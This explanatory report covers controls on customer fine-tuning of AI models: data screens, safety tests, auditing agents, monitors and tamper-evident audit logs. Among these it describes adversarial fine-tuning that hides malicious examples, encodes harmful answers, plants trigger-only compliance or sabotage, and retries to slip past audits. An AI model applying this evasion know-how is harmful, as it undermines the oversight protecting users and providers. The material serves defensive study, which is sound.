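The four categories don't cover the main risk for either example customer. A model that reveals a patient's address or writes working malware could pass, because neither output contains violence or hate. Microsoft makes customers responsible for removing personal information from their data and advises them to check the tuned model for overfitting. The hospital could check for memorisation by adding twenty invented patients to the training notes and keeping twenty similar ones out. If the model correctly completes the first group's addresses far more often than the second group's, it has memorised its data.

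### Screening the data

Data screening catches careless customers and attackers who make little effort to disguise their data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran the datasets from eight known attacks through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, 1% of the examples were malicious and hidden among ordinary ones. The filter flagged only examples from the harmless 99%, including a passage about what death is. Discharge notes often mention death, overdoses and self-harm, so the hospital can expect false alarms too.

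Better filters won't fully solve this. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that data with little effect on its own can create a hidden problem when combined with other data. A dataset that passes screening should therefore still go through every later check, and a provider that mixes its own data into a job should test the model trained on the full mixture.

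The screen can also block legitimate work. In a February 2025 post on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a customer wrote that her organization had approval to modify its content filters, which screen a deployed model's inputs and outputs (Ayala, 2025). Its tuning job still failed with the error "violence (70)". The organization needed the flagged examples to build a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. Ayala asked whether the approval could extend to the training checks.

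Microsoft was right to keep the two permissions apart. A content filter sits outside the model and the provider can switch it back on at any time, whereas training data changes the model itself, and that change stays with the model wherever it is used. Microsoft's description of roles also lists uploading tuning data, deploying tuned models and creating content filters as separate operations, so approval for one shouldn't implicitly grant another.

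The fault is that customers apparently had no way to apply for the second permission. The screen also gives too little weight to what the model would learn. In a typical classifier dataset, the violent text is the input and the desired output is a one-word label, so training teaches the model to recognise violence. The security firm would have the same trouble with a screen for malicious code, because its malware reports contain a lot of it.

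A provider could exempt one category of content in one dataset, identified by its hash, for one stated task. The screen would still run and would stop the job if it flagged anything outside that category. The usual tests on the finished model would show whether the exempted data had done any harm.

### Enforcing the limits

The second gate compares the job's settings with the customer's grant. It is the most reliable of the five because a learning rate is either within its range or outside it. The check has to run on the training machines as well as in the form the customer fills in. It should also look for dangerous combinations, such as a tiny learning rate with detailed loss values.

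Graders need a different kind of check. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025) describes one function that validates a grader's configuration before a job starts and another that runs the grader on model outputs. A grader with a valid configuration can still reward the wrong thing, so the provider could use something like the second function to score sample answers, some harmful and some harmless, and hold the job if the harmful ones score higher. This check works only if the provider runs the grader.

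### Testing every usable checkpoint

Muralidharan explains that a customer can pause a job on Microsoft's service after as little as one training step. Pausing creates a checkpoint, which the customer can deploy only after it passes the safety evaluation. Without that condition, a customer could avoid the final evaluation by pausing just before training ends.

Customers can also copy a checkpoint to another region or subscription within their organization, train it further there and deploy it independently. Deleting the original doesn't affect the copy. If the provider ties each test result to the model's hash, as it does with deployment tokens, an unchanged copy can keep its result.

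The tests can go wrong. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's safety evaluation. The training data paired requests to analyse data with plans for doing so. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, random seed and settings, and this time it failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying.

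This was almost certainly a fault in the test, since nothing the customer controlled had changed. A provider can catch many such faults by keeping a few dozen tuned models that people have already judged safe or unsafe, and running each new version of the test on them before using it on customers' models. It should also tell the customer which version of the test produced the verdict. If a customer shows that an identical job passed last month, a person should review the case.

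### Auditing agents

A fixed set of questions makes occasional errors and, worse, can miss tuned models that comply with harmful requests only when they take a special form known to the attacker but not the tester. Egler and colleagues therefore built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates each job with tools. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, and rewrite those requests to match patterns it finds in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

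They tested the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, on one model from each of the eight attacks and on five harmless ones. Each model went through 20 separate audits for every combination of tools. The share of audits that detected an attack depended on how many false alarms the provider would accept:

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
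| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The adapted benchmark made a large difference because the agent could question the model using what it learned from the data. With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, including two that hid harmful answers in a code.

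More tools also made the agent more likely to flag honest customers' models. Some of these alarms were fair, since harmless tuning had weakened the models' refusals. Others were mistaken, and both example customers could face similar ones. The agent gave high risk scores to a model trained on protein and disease data because it mistook the material for false medical information, and it treated a model trained on insecure code for teaching purposes as suspicious.

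The false-alarm rates are rough estimates. There were only 100 audits of harmless models for each combination of tools, so a rate of 1% means one false alarm. The true rate could be as high as about 5% even if the audits were independent, and all the audits came from the same five models.

Combining audits increased detection. Another agent reviewed ten audits of each model and investigated further, using only the data and questions to the models. It detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, while a single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%. An audit cost about $1 and the tuning job cost $120 on average, so ten audits would add less than a tenth to the cost of the job, not counting the final review.

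*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) continues this line of work by looking for tasks on which poisoned training has biased a model's answers. It first draws up a shortlist of suspicious tasks, because testing every candidate task flagged most of the clean models. The full method wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of another 48, depending on the random seed. The repeated false alarms came from words that the models had properly learned from their training data. One model used "record" in almost every response because its task required it, and a hospital's summariser would surely repeat certain words too.

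In 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods. It also released a technique that trains a model to report what it learned during tuning. In a test, Anthropic's audits caught a model trained to sabotage its work, but the sabotage was overt, and a competent attacker would try to be subtle.

### The rates applied to 100,000 jobs

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 tuning jobs in a year and 20 of them are malicious. If d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the provider catches 20d malicious jobs and wrongly flags 99,980f honest ones:

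| Auditor | Malicious jobs caught | Malicious jobs missed | Honest jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, 1% false alarms | 11.2 | 8.8 | 1,000 |
| All tools, 5% false alarms | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4,999 |
| Ten audits and a final review | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0 at the measured rate; 100 if the true rate is 0.1% |

With the first auditor, about 1 in 90 flagged jobs is malicious. As with customer verification, nearly everyone flagged is honest, so an alarm should only hold the model until a person has reviewed it. At half an hour each, 1,011 flagged jobs would take one reviewer about three months. That seems affordable for a business of this size, and most honest customers whose jobs are flagged would wait a day or two.

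Setting the same auditor to flag more jobs, so that its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%, catches less than one extra malicious job and flags 4,000 more legitimate ones. For riskier customers, the provider should add a different kind of check instead.

The numbers also hold only if criminals use the eight attacks equally often, and real criminals would presumably choose whichever ones get through. Like refused applicants, they could also try again. If the audits are independent, a 44% chance of passing one becomes an 82% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The provider should therefore review a customer's failed jobs together and require a person's approval after the second failure.

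### Approving deployment and monitoring use

The provider's tests can show that the hospital's model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb, but not that its summaries state the right dose of warfarin. The fourth gate therefore needs someone from the customer's side who knows the work and did not train the model. The hospital's clinical reviewer could compare a hundred summaries with the original notes, including extra examples of rare conditions. The approval should list the model's hash, the software that may call the model and the staff who may see its answers.

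Monitoring is the only gate applied to real requests, including any special form of request that the earlier tests missed. It is easier when the permission is narrow. The ward software should send only discharge notes, so a request in any other format is suspicious even if its content looks harmless. Microsoft advises monitoring GPT-5.4 in particular after launch, and says this model is more likely than earlier versions to produce harmful content when summarising.

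Reading everything with a large model is expensive, so a cheaper check can first select what needs a full audit. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this on records of AI agents' actions. In two simulated scenarios, the system caught all ten attacks with or without the cheaper check. The check reduced the average number of audits per run from 14.8 to 2.4 in one scenario and from 6.5 to 0.5 in the other.

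Adjusting the system's instructions raised detection from 47.5% to 95.0% on the cases used for the adjustment, while false alarms rose only from 5.0% to 7.5%. The adjusted system did worse on other cases, where detection rose from 31.7% to 78.0% and false alarms doubled from 12.1% to 24.2%. A provider should therefore judge a monitor by cases that played no part in its design. At a false-alarm rate of 24.2%, a thousand harmless runs would produce 242 alarms, and reviewers would soon stop reading them carefully.

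### Which checks depend on the tier

Tier 1 customers don't train models, so only monitoring applies to them. For the others, the checks might increase as follows, with each row adding to the rows above:

| Tier | Before and during training | Before deployment or download | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Guided tuning | Automatic data screen; limit on passes | Standard safety tests; approval by the customer's reviewer | Automatic monitor |
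| 3. Adjustable tuning | Trial of each grader; ranges for every setting | Auditing agent; comparison with the original base model | Comparison of requests with the stated purpose |
| 4. Programmable training | A person's review of the training plan; running count of calls | Ten audits; approval by the provider's staff | A person's review of regular samples |
| 5. Custody of weights | Same as tier 4, for any training before the handover | Tests of what the model could do without its safeguards | The customer's own monitoring, under contract |

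Tier 4 depends most on testing the finished model, because a custom loss function can reverse the effect of training data that looked harmless. At tier 5, the provider learns little from testing refusals, since the customer can train them away. The provider has to base the handover decision on how dangerous the model would be without them.

Some checks should stay on for every customer that trains a model, whatever it pays and however well the provider knows it:

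- The data screen runs on every dataset the provider receives. An exemption can cover a category of content but can't turn the screen off.
- The service enforces the limits in the customer's grant on every job.
- Every checkpoint passes the safety tests before anyone can deploy or download it.
- Someone who didn't train the model approves its deployment.
- The provider monitors hosted models and can suspend one at once.

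The hospital may reasonably refuse to let the provider's staff read its patients' notes. An automatic monitor can instead run inside the hospital's private workspace and send alarms to the hospital's reviewer. The provider learns only how many alarms there were and whether the hospital dealt with them. If the hospital ignores them, the provider can suspend the model without reading any notes.

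## Audit trails and access reviews

Even with all five gates in place, a faulty model will sometimes reach the wards. When a doctor finds a wrong dose in a summary, the hospital has to work out which model wrote it, what that model was trained on and who approved it, perhaps after some of the people involved have left. To do this, the hospital needs an audit trail, a protected record of who did what to which object, when and under which permission. The record also shows which permissions people use, so it is the main evidence in an access review, where the hospital and the provider decide which permissions to renew.

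### The record of one training job

The complete record for one of the hospital's jobs might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job | 7731, 14 October 2026 |
| Organization | The hospital, tier 3 |
| Person | Staff number E-17 |
| Role | Training engineer |
| Token | T-90c2, issued under decision 5518 |
| Base model | One exact version, hash 3fa1… |
| Parent | Summary adapter 2, hash 8e5b… |
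| Dataset | 4,200 discharge notes with summaries, hash b7c4…, uploaded by R-04 |
| Settings | Three passes; learning-rate multiplier 1; batch size 16; adapter size 8 |
| Evaluation | Passed safety test version 12; memorised 0 of 20 invented patients; 98 of 100 sampled summaries acceptable |
| Approver | Staff number C-02, clinical reviewer, 16 October |
| Resulting model | Summary adapter 3, hash d41c… |

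The service adds a new entry to the audit trail at each stage, under the same job number, and never edits an earlier one. It can't write the whole record at once because nobody has approved the model yet when training ends.

The record identifies files by hash because a name such as "latest version" will refer to a different file next month. It includes the role because E-17 may have a different job by the time anyone reviews the record. The settings should be the values the training machines used, which may differ from those requested. For a tier 4 customer with its own training loop, the entry should give the number of calls to each function and the values received from any custom loss function.

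Thinking Machines Lab gives administrators an API for fetching Tinker's audit log. A customer could use it to copy entries to its own systems, where someone who broke into the provider's systems couldn't reach them.

### Tracing a wrong dose

Suppose that in late November a summary gives a patient's warfarin dose as 5 mg when the doctor's note has .5 mg. The hospital can trace the error in six steps:

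1. The ward software saved the model's hash, d41c…, with the summary.
2. A search for that hash leads to job 7731, and from there to the engineer, the dataset and the approval by C-02.
3. The engineer runs the same note through the parent, 8e5b…, which gives the right dose. The fault probably arrived with job 7731.
4. The records officer fetches the dataset, confirms that its hash is still b7c4… and searches it for warfarin. In 60 of the example summaries, all from one clinic, the software had dropped the decimal point.
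5. The engineer trains again without those 60 examples and the error disappears, which is good evidence that they caused it.
6. A search in the other direction finds every model trained on the same dataset or descended from d41c…, and the hospital withdraws those too.

The record also helps the hospital judge the approver fairly. The 60 faulty examples were 1.4% of the dataset, so a random sample of 100 had about a 24% chance of including none of them. C-02 may have read every summary in the sample carefully without seeing the problem.

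Lineage, the chain of parents behind a model, matters for privacy as well. If D(m) is the data used in the job that made model m, everything the model may have learned in customization is

D\*(m) = D(m) ∪ D\*(parent(m))

where D\* of the original base model is empty. Bhatt and colleagues' rule, under which people may use a model only if they may read all its training documents, should apply to D\*(m). If the hospital trained adapter 2 on psychiatry notes and left them out of job 7731, adapter 3 may still contain them.

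An exact copy of a model has the same hash as the original, so a copy in another project can be traced to the job that created the original. Merging an adapter into its base model or compressing the weights changes the hash, so the service has to log each conversion to keep the model traceable. Hashes and logs can't trace a model that a customer downloads and then alters on its own machines.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

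Anyone blamed for the wrong dose would have a motive to edit the log. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the entry itself. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

so changing entry 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every hash after it. But whoever controls the log can recompute all of those, and the edited chain will look perfectly consistent. Somebody else therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. The timestamping company Surety has published one in the *New York Times* classifieds since 1995. A provider could simply send its latest hash to the hospital every night.

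A chain is slow to check, though. To confirm that one old entry belongs under the latest hash, the hospital needs every entry since, or at least a hash of each, and there could be a million. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes a₁ to a₄,

root = H(H(a₁, a₂), H(a₃, a₄))

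To prove that the third entry is in the log, the provider supplies a₄ and H(a₁, a₂). The hospital hashes its own copy of the entry, combines that hash with the two supplied, and compares the result with the root it already holds. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hospital sees only hashes of the other entries, so it cannot read anything about the security firm's jobs. The provider can use a similarly short proof to show that today's log begins with an unaltered copy of yesterday's.

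### Certificate Transparency

The web has used Merkle trees this way for more than a decade. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and in 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them, created a false certificate for Google's sites. Laurie, Langley and Kasper, three engineers at Google, published a remedy called Certificate Transparency in 2013. It works like this:

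1. The issuer submits each certificate to public logs, which store certificates in Merkle trees.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that comes without such promises. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018.
4. Website owners watch the logs for certificates that they didn't request.

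In 2015 Google found one in the logs for google.com, which Symantec had issued without permission.

The third step is the most worth copying. A provider's deployment service can refuse to run any model that lacks proof of a logged training record, so nobody can skip the log and still run the model there. The fourth step also matters. The hospital's security staff should get a notice of every job in the hospital's name, because only they know that no training was planned for Sunday night.

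A dishonest log operator can still show different customers different trees, each internally consistent. Customers can detect this only by comparing roots, either directly or through an outside auditor who collects them.

Neither a chain nor a tree can show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the engineer used a colleague's account, the log will contain the colleague's staff number. Chains and trees also can't reveal an event that no system recorded, such as an administrator copying weights straight from a disk, or recover logs that nobody kept, which hampered Microsoft's investigation of the Storm-0558 intrusion. The provider can find some gaps by comparing the log with records kept for other purposes. If the billing system counted 410 hours of training for the hospital last month and the job records add up to 380, someone should explain the other 30.

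### How much content to keep

Ansari notes that monitoring every query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring each training run does not. The record of job 7731 contains no patient names, but it is harder to decide how long to keep the notes and answers that its hashes refer to.

Microsoft keeps only the verdict of its safety evaluation. This protects the hospital's data, but the verdict alone isn't enough to settle a dispute like that of the OpenAI customer whose identical job passed once and then failed. Also keeping the test's version and the score in each category would help without revealing anything about patients.

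By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which leaves their content out of those logs, but fine-tuning isn't eligible. OpenAI stores tuning jobs and uploaded files until the customer deletes them, so a hospital with zero retention for its ward software would still have to delete the notes it uploaded for training.

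Thirty days can also be too short for the hospital, which may discover a wrong dose only when the patient is readmitted two months later. The hospital should save each summary and the model's hash in the patient's record, where the doctors need the summary anyway.

Zero retention makes some misuse harder to find, because a criminal can split a task into requests that each look harmless. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic had imposed 30-day data retention on business customers who wanted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later announced a program in which customers with zero-retention policies would keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

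OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content to appeal. Access tiers already depend on this system, since OpenAI tells customers with zero retention to set it up before using GPT-6 Cyber.

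The weakness is that the party under suspicion holds the evidence. A dishonest security firm could refuse to share its requests or alter them before sharing them. A provider could guard against alteration by keeping the Merkle root of each day's requests, which has no readable content. It can't force the firm to share anything, but it can suspend a firm that refuses. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work on such systems, Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

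For training data, a provider has three main choices:

| What the provider keeps | What it can establish later | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | Whether a file that someone produces is the original | Useless if nobody still has the file |
| An encrypted copy under the customer's key | The content, if the customer allows it | The customer can refuse or lose the key |
| A full copy | The content, at any time | A thief or a court order can reach it |

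Encrypted copies often use two layers of keys. One key encrypts the data, and the customer's key service encrypts that key. OpenAI says its version needs only permission to encrypt and decrypt with the customer's key, so the customer can make the stored copy unreadable by withdrawing that permission. Until then, the provider's systems can read it.

The hospital would do best to keep the dataset for as long as it uses the model or any model derived from it, and to leave only hashes with the provider. The security firm's malware reports are less private, so leaving a full copy with the provider would speed up investigations with little loss of privacy.

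Short pieces of data can be recovered from their hashes by trying every possible value. A ten-digit patient number has only ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all and find the match within seconds. The service should therefore add a secret random value to each item before hashing it.

If the hospital also has to erase a patient's note, the file no longer matches the hash b7c4…, and the hospital can't prove that the rest is unchanged. Building the dataset's hash as a Merkle root over individual notes solves this problem too. The hospital deletes the note and its random value, keeps the note's hash, and can still verify the other 4,199 notes.

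### European duties in December 2026

The EU AI Act will require part of this record for high-risk systems. These systems must log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both the provider and the organization using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, and National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. A model that recommends doses is much more likely to count as high-risk than one that only summarizes a doctor's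 note, which may never qualify.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested a model and give information to companies that build on it. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote after the political agreement in May that the amendment would not delay these duties or the start of enforcement by the EU's AI Office on 2 August 2026. The final text expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

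A customer that modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider in law, with the documentation duties limited to the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the line at more than one third of the computing used to train the original. Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. When a customer fully fine-tunes a model, N is the same as before, so the comparison comes down to tokens. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the line is at 5 trillion. The hospital's 4,200 notes, at 1,500 tokens each and three passes, come to 18.9 million, about 265,000 times too few, and training an adapter needs somewhat less computing than the formula gives. A customer that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is in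 the Act's systemic-risk class.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, yet would fall far below the compute threshold. A provider should therefore log every job in full, regardless of who is legally responsible for the result. Purpose can also matter more than compute, since an organization that puts a general model to a high-risk use can become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything.

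### Who renews permissions, and when

Nobody should renew their own access. At the hospital, an engineer's manager should renew the engineer's role memberships, because the manager knows whether the engineer still does the job. The records officer should decide who may still train on the notes. The provider renews the hospital's grant and tier, and a security specialist checks once a year that each role still contains the right permissions.

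The payment card industry's security standard requires a review of user accounts at least every six months, which seems about right for tier 3. A provider might review tier 2 once a year and tiers 4 and 5 every three months. If people change jobs at random times, a six-month cycle leaves an outdated permission in place for three months on average, so some events should start a review immediately:

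| Event | What happens at once | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes job or leaves | Their old roles end that day | The new manager, if there is one |
| The provider adds a base model | Nobody can train it without a new grant | The provider |
| A permission goes unused for 90 days | The service suspends it | The person's manager |
| A customer changes owner | No new downloads or base models | The provider, which repeats its checks on affiliation and purpose |

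If a reviewer doesn't reply, the permission should lapse, except for the ward software's permission to query the model. Doctors may be relying on the model during a night shift, so that review should go to a more senior manager instead.

OpenAI's review of access for Cursor, a widely used coding tool, is a recent example of a review after a change of owner. Euronext reported that SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies.

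OpenAI praised Cursor's team and had worked with it for nearly four years, so a review of only how Cursor had used the models would have given OpenAI no reason to act. OpenAI gave developers 76 days' notice on existing models but withheld future ones from the start. That is a sensible approach to any change of ownership, since stopping a hosted model overnight mostly hurts the people who depend on it.

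The event that triggers a review doesn't determine its outcome, however. Within hours, Anthropic, which has a partnership with SpaceX, said it planned to add computing capacity for its Claude models in Cursor. OpenAI and SpaceX are also rivals, and an outsider can't easily tell how much that affected the decision. A provider that wants customers to trust its reviews should state the trigger, the notice period and the grounds for refusal in the contract, and log the reason for each decision.

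### Spotting a review done by rote

A manager with 300 permissions to renew before lunch may just tick them all. The log of the review itself can reveal this. Here are two imaginary managers:

| Measure | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Median time per decision | 2 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Renewed | 300 | 276 |
| Unused permissions renewed | 40 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
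| Planted errors caught | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A high renewal rate is weak evidence that a manager is renewing permissions without checking them, because most of the permissions may be in order. But if the staff directory shows that 20 people on the list have changed jobs since the last review and the manager removed no one's access, the manager probably didn't check the list. Managers can easily fake the time spent on each decision by leaving the page open.

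Planted errors are the best of these measures. The security team adds a few permissions that are plainly wrong, such as training rights for a dummy account in the catering department, and makes sure the account can't do anything. If the team plants five errors and a careful manager catches each one 80% of the time, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Managers might respond by removing anything unfamiliar, so the team should also count how many removals it has to reverse within a month.

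The same test works for model approvals. The hospital could slip a few summaries with an altered dose into the hundred that the clinical reviewer reads, then record with the approval how many of them the reviewer caught.

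## How permission schemes failed in operating systems

The problem of managers renewing everything on a list has precedents in operating systems, which have had permission schemes for half a century. Researchers have studied several schemes whose rules looked sound but gave poor results. Each failure suggests a test that a customization service should pass before anyone relies on its permissions.

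### Root and the programs that borrow its rights

Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, gives every user a number. User 0, called root, can do anything to any file. Ordinary users sometimes need a little of that power, for example to put a message in the mail queue, so the owner of a program can mark it to run with the owner's rights instead of the caller's. When root owns such a program, it is supposed to use root's rights for one task and then give them up.

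Chen, Wagner and Dean (2002), in *Setuid Demystified*, studied why programs often failed to do so. A running program has three user IDs: the real ID of whoever started it, the effective ID that the system checks, and a saved ID that lets the program restore earlier rights. To give up root for good, the program has to remove it from all three. The standard command for this, setuid, doesn't always do that:

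| System | If the program is running as root | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris | Changes all three IDs | Changes only the effective ID |
| FreeBSD | Changes all three IDs | Changes all three IDs |

On Linux and Solaris, the command reports success in both cases, so the programmer can't tell which one happened.

Sendmail, a widely used mail program, went wrong this way twice. Version 8.10.1 used setuid to give up root before handling risky requests. Because of a bug in Linux, a user could make the command change only the effective ID, so an attacker who took control of sendmail could get root back. The developers later improved least privilege by running sendmail with the rights of a special mail group instead of as root. But the matching command for groups removes a group completely only when the program is running as root, so sendmail kept the mail group's rights after apparently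 dropping them.

Chen and colleagues found errors in the manuals too, so they tested the systems directly. Their software put a program into each combination of IDs, tried every command and recorded the result. Three 32-bit IDs have 2⁹⁶ combinations, but Unix treats all users other than root alike, so eight combinations cover a program that switches between root and one other user. They advised programmers to use a clearer command that sets each ID separately, read the IDs back, and then check that an attempt to regain root fails.

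A similar error was found in 2026 in sudo, a program that lets approved users run commands as root. Sudo was supposed to give up its rights before starting a mail program, but it carried on even if that step failed, according to GCVE (2026), a public database of security flaws. Red Hat issued fixes for its Linux releases 6 to 10. The fix makes sudo stop if it can't give up its rights (TuxCare, 2026). In *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*, Stanescu (2026) explains that an attacker needed other flaws as well to gain root, and that a newer rewrite of sudo was unaffected because it doesn't send email notifications. Leaving out this minor feature avoided the risk, much as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism would predict.

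Miller (2025), in *CVE-2025-32463*, announced a more serious sudo flaw that let users not listed in sudo's rules run any command as root. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* that attackers were reportedly using it. The administrators' rules may have been perfect, but sudo itself had all of root's rights, so one bug was enough to bypass them. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, proposed splitting such programs so that only a small part has special rights and a mistake elsewhere does less damage.

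The sendmail problem can arise whenever a training machine switches customers. After finishing the hospital's job, the machine should have no access to the discharge notes. Before starting the security firm's job, the service should try to read the notes with whatever permissions the machine still has. It should take the machine out of use unless the storage system refuses the request, and a timeout does not count as a refusal.

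### Linux capabilities and the new root

Linux's developers tried to solve the problem by dividing root's power into pieces, which they called capabilities. Unlike Dennis and Van Horn's tokens of the same name, a Linux capability is a mark on a running program that allows a class of operations and usually names no object, so a program with CAP_KILL can send a stop signal to any other program. In the terms used for capability systems, this is ambient authority. Chen and colleagues call the name "capability" "a bit of a misnomer" and blame it on POSIX, a standard for Unix systems.

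The intended rule was that each program would get only the pieces it needed. Linux 3.2 had 36 of them, but Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, found that one had absorbed a large share of the privileged operations. He counted the places in Linux's source code that check for a capability, and Kerrisk (2019), in *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*, later added a figure for Linux 5.2:

| Code counted | Checks for any capability | Checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN | Share |
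|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.2, main code | 147 | 23 | 16% |
| Linux 3.2, main code | 552 | 167 | 30% |
| Linux 3.2, all code | 1,167 | 451 | 39% |
| Linux 5.2, all code | | | Just over 45% |

Between the two versions, developers added 405 checks to the main code, which leaves out device drivers and every processor type except x86. Of these checks, 144, or 36%, went to CAP_SYS_ADMIN. An even spread over 36 capabilities would have given each about 3%. The count treats every check equally, so it doesn't measure how dangerous each operation is. But Kerrisk also noted that a program with CAP_SYS_ADMIN had several ways to gain all the other capabilities, which is why he called it "the new root".

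Linux's CAP_SYS_ADMIN became a catch-all capability without anyone planning it. Developers who added a privileged feature had to choose a capability for it, with little guidance and no central authority to ask. They often chose CAP_SYS_ADMIN because system administrators would probably use the feature and the name contained "admin". Creating a new capability for each feature would have caused the opposite problem, too many capabilities to manage, which is close to role explosion.

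Some readers of Kerrisk's article defended the catch-all. One pointed out that if developers put a new operation under an existing narrow capability, every program with that capability gains the operation without anyone deciding that it should. Another argued that forty capabilities that each lead to root are no better than one. Both objections seem right, and they imply that splitting a capability is worthwhile only if the new piece can't be used to obtain the rest.

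Linux has since moved some operations into capabilities of their own. Linux man-pages' *capabilities* records that version 5.8 did this for performance monitoring, to separate it from the "overloaded" CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Linux man-pages also lists a similar change for BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Kerrisk had recommended that Linux keep accepting the old capability after such a split so that existing programs would still work. The drawback is that a program with CAP_SYS_ADMIN loses no privileges until somebody replaces that capability with the narrower one.

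A customization service would risk the same drift with a permission called "manage models". It might at first cover renaming a model, then copying one to another project, then downloading it. The provider can catch this by keeping one dummy account for each permission. For each software release, a script tries every operation from every account, including granting the account more permissions, and compares the results with those from the previous release. With 16 permissions and 40 operations, a computer can finish all 640 attempts in minutes. A person should then approve any operation that a permission newly allows before customers receive the release.

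### Android permissions that few people read

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation so that the user could cancel if the app requested too many. This depended on developers requesting only what their apps needed and on users reading the list.

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined whether developers request only the permissions their apps need. Its tool, Stowaway, finds the system functions an app calls and compares the permissions they require with those the app requests. About a third of the 940 apps tested requested permissions they didn't use. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 functions, while the paper's tests found 1,259 that needed one. Developers were often trying to follow least privilege but had to guess, so carelessness wasn't the main reason for the unneeded requests.

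The users did worse. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 people online and watched 25 others use their phones in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know that the permissions existed. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The laboratory group was small and the survey relied on people's own reports, but the agreement between such different methods makes the 17% figure more credible.

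In 2015, Android 6 began asking for sensitive permissions, such as location or the microphone, when an app first needed them, and users could refuse one permission and keep the app. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera et al., 2015) had already recorded how apps used permissions on 36 people's phones. At least 80% of these people would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. Bonné and colleagues (2017) then followed 157 people using the newer system for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests. The two rates come from different people and different kinds of question, so they don't show that users accepted requests they disliked. But the 16% refusal rate does show that many people were making choices, which the installation screen had rarely led them to do.

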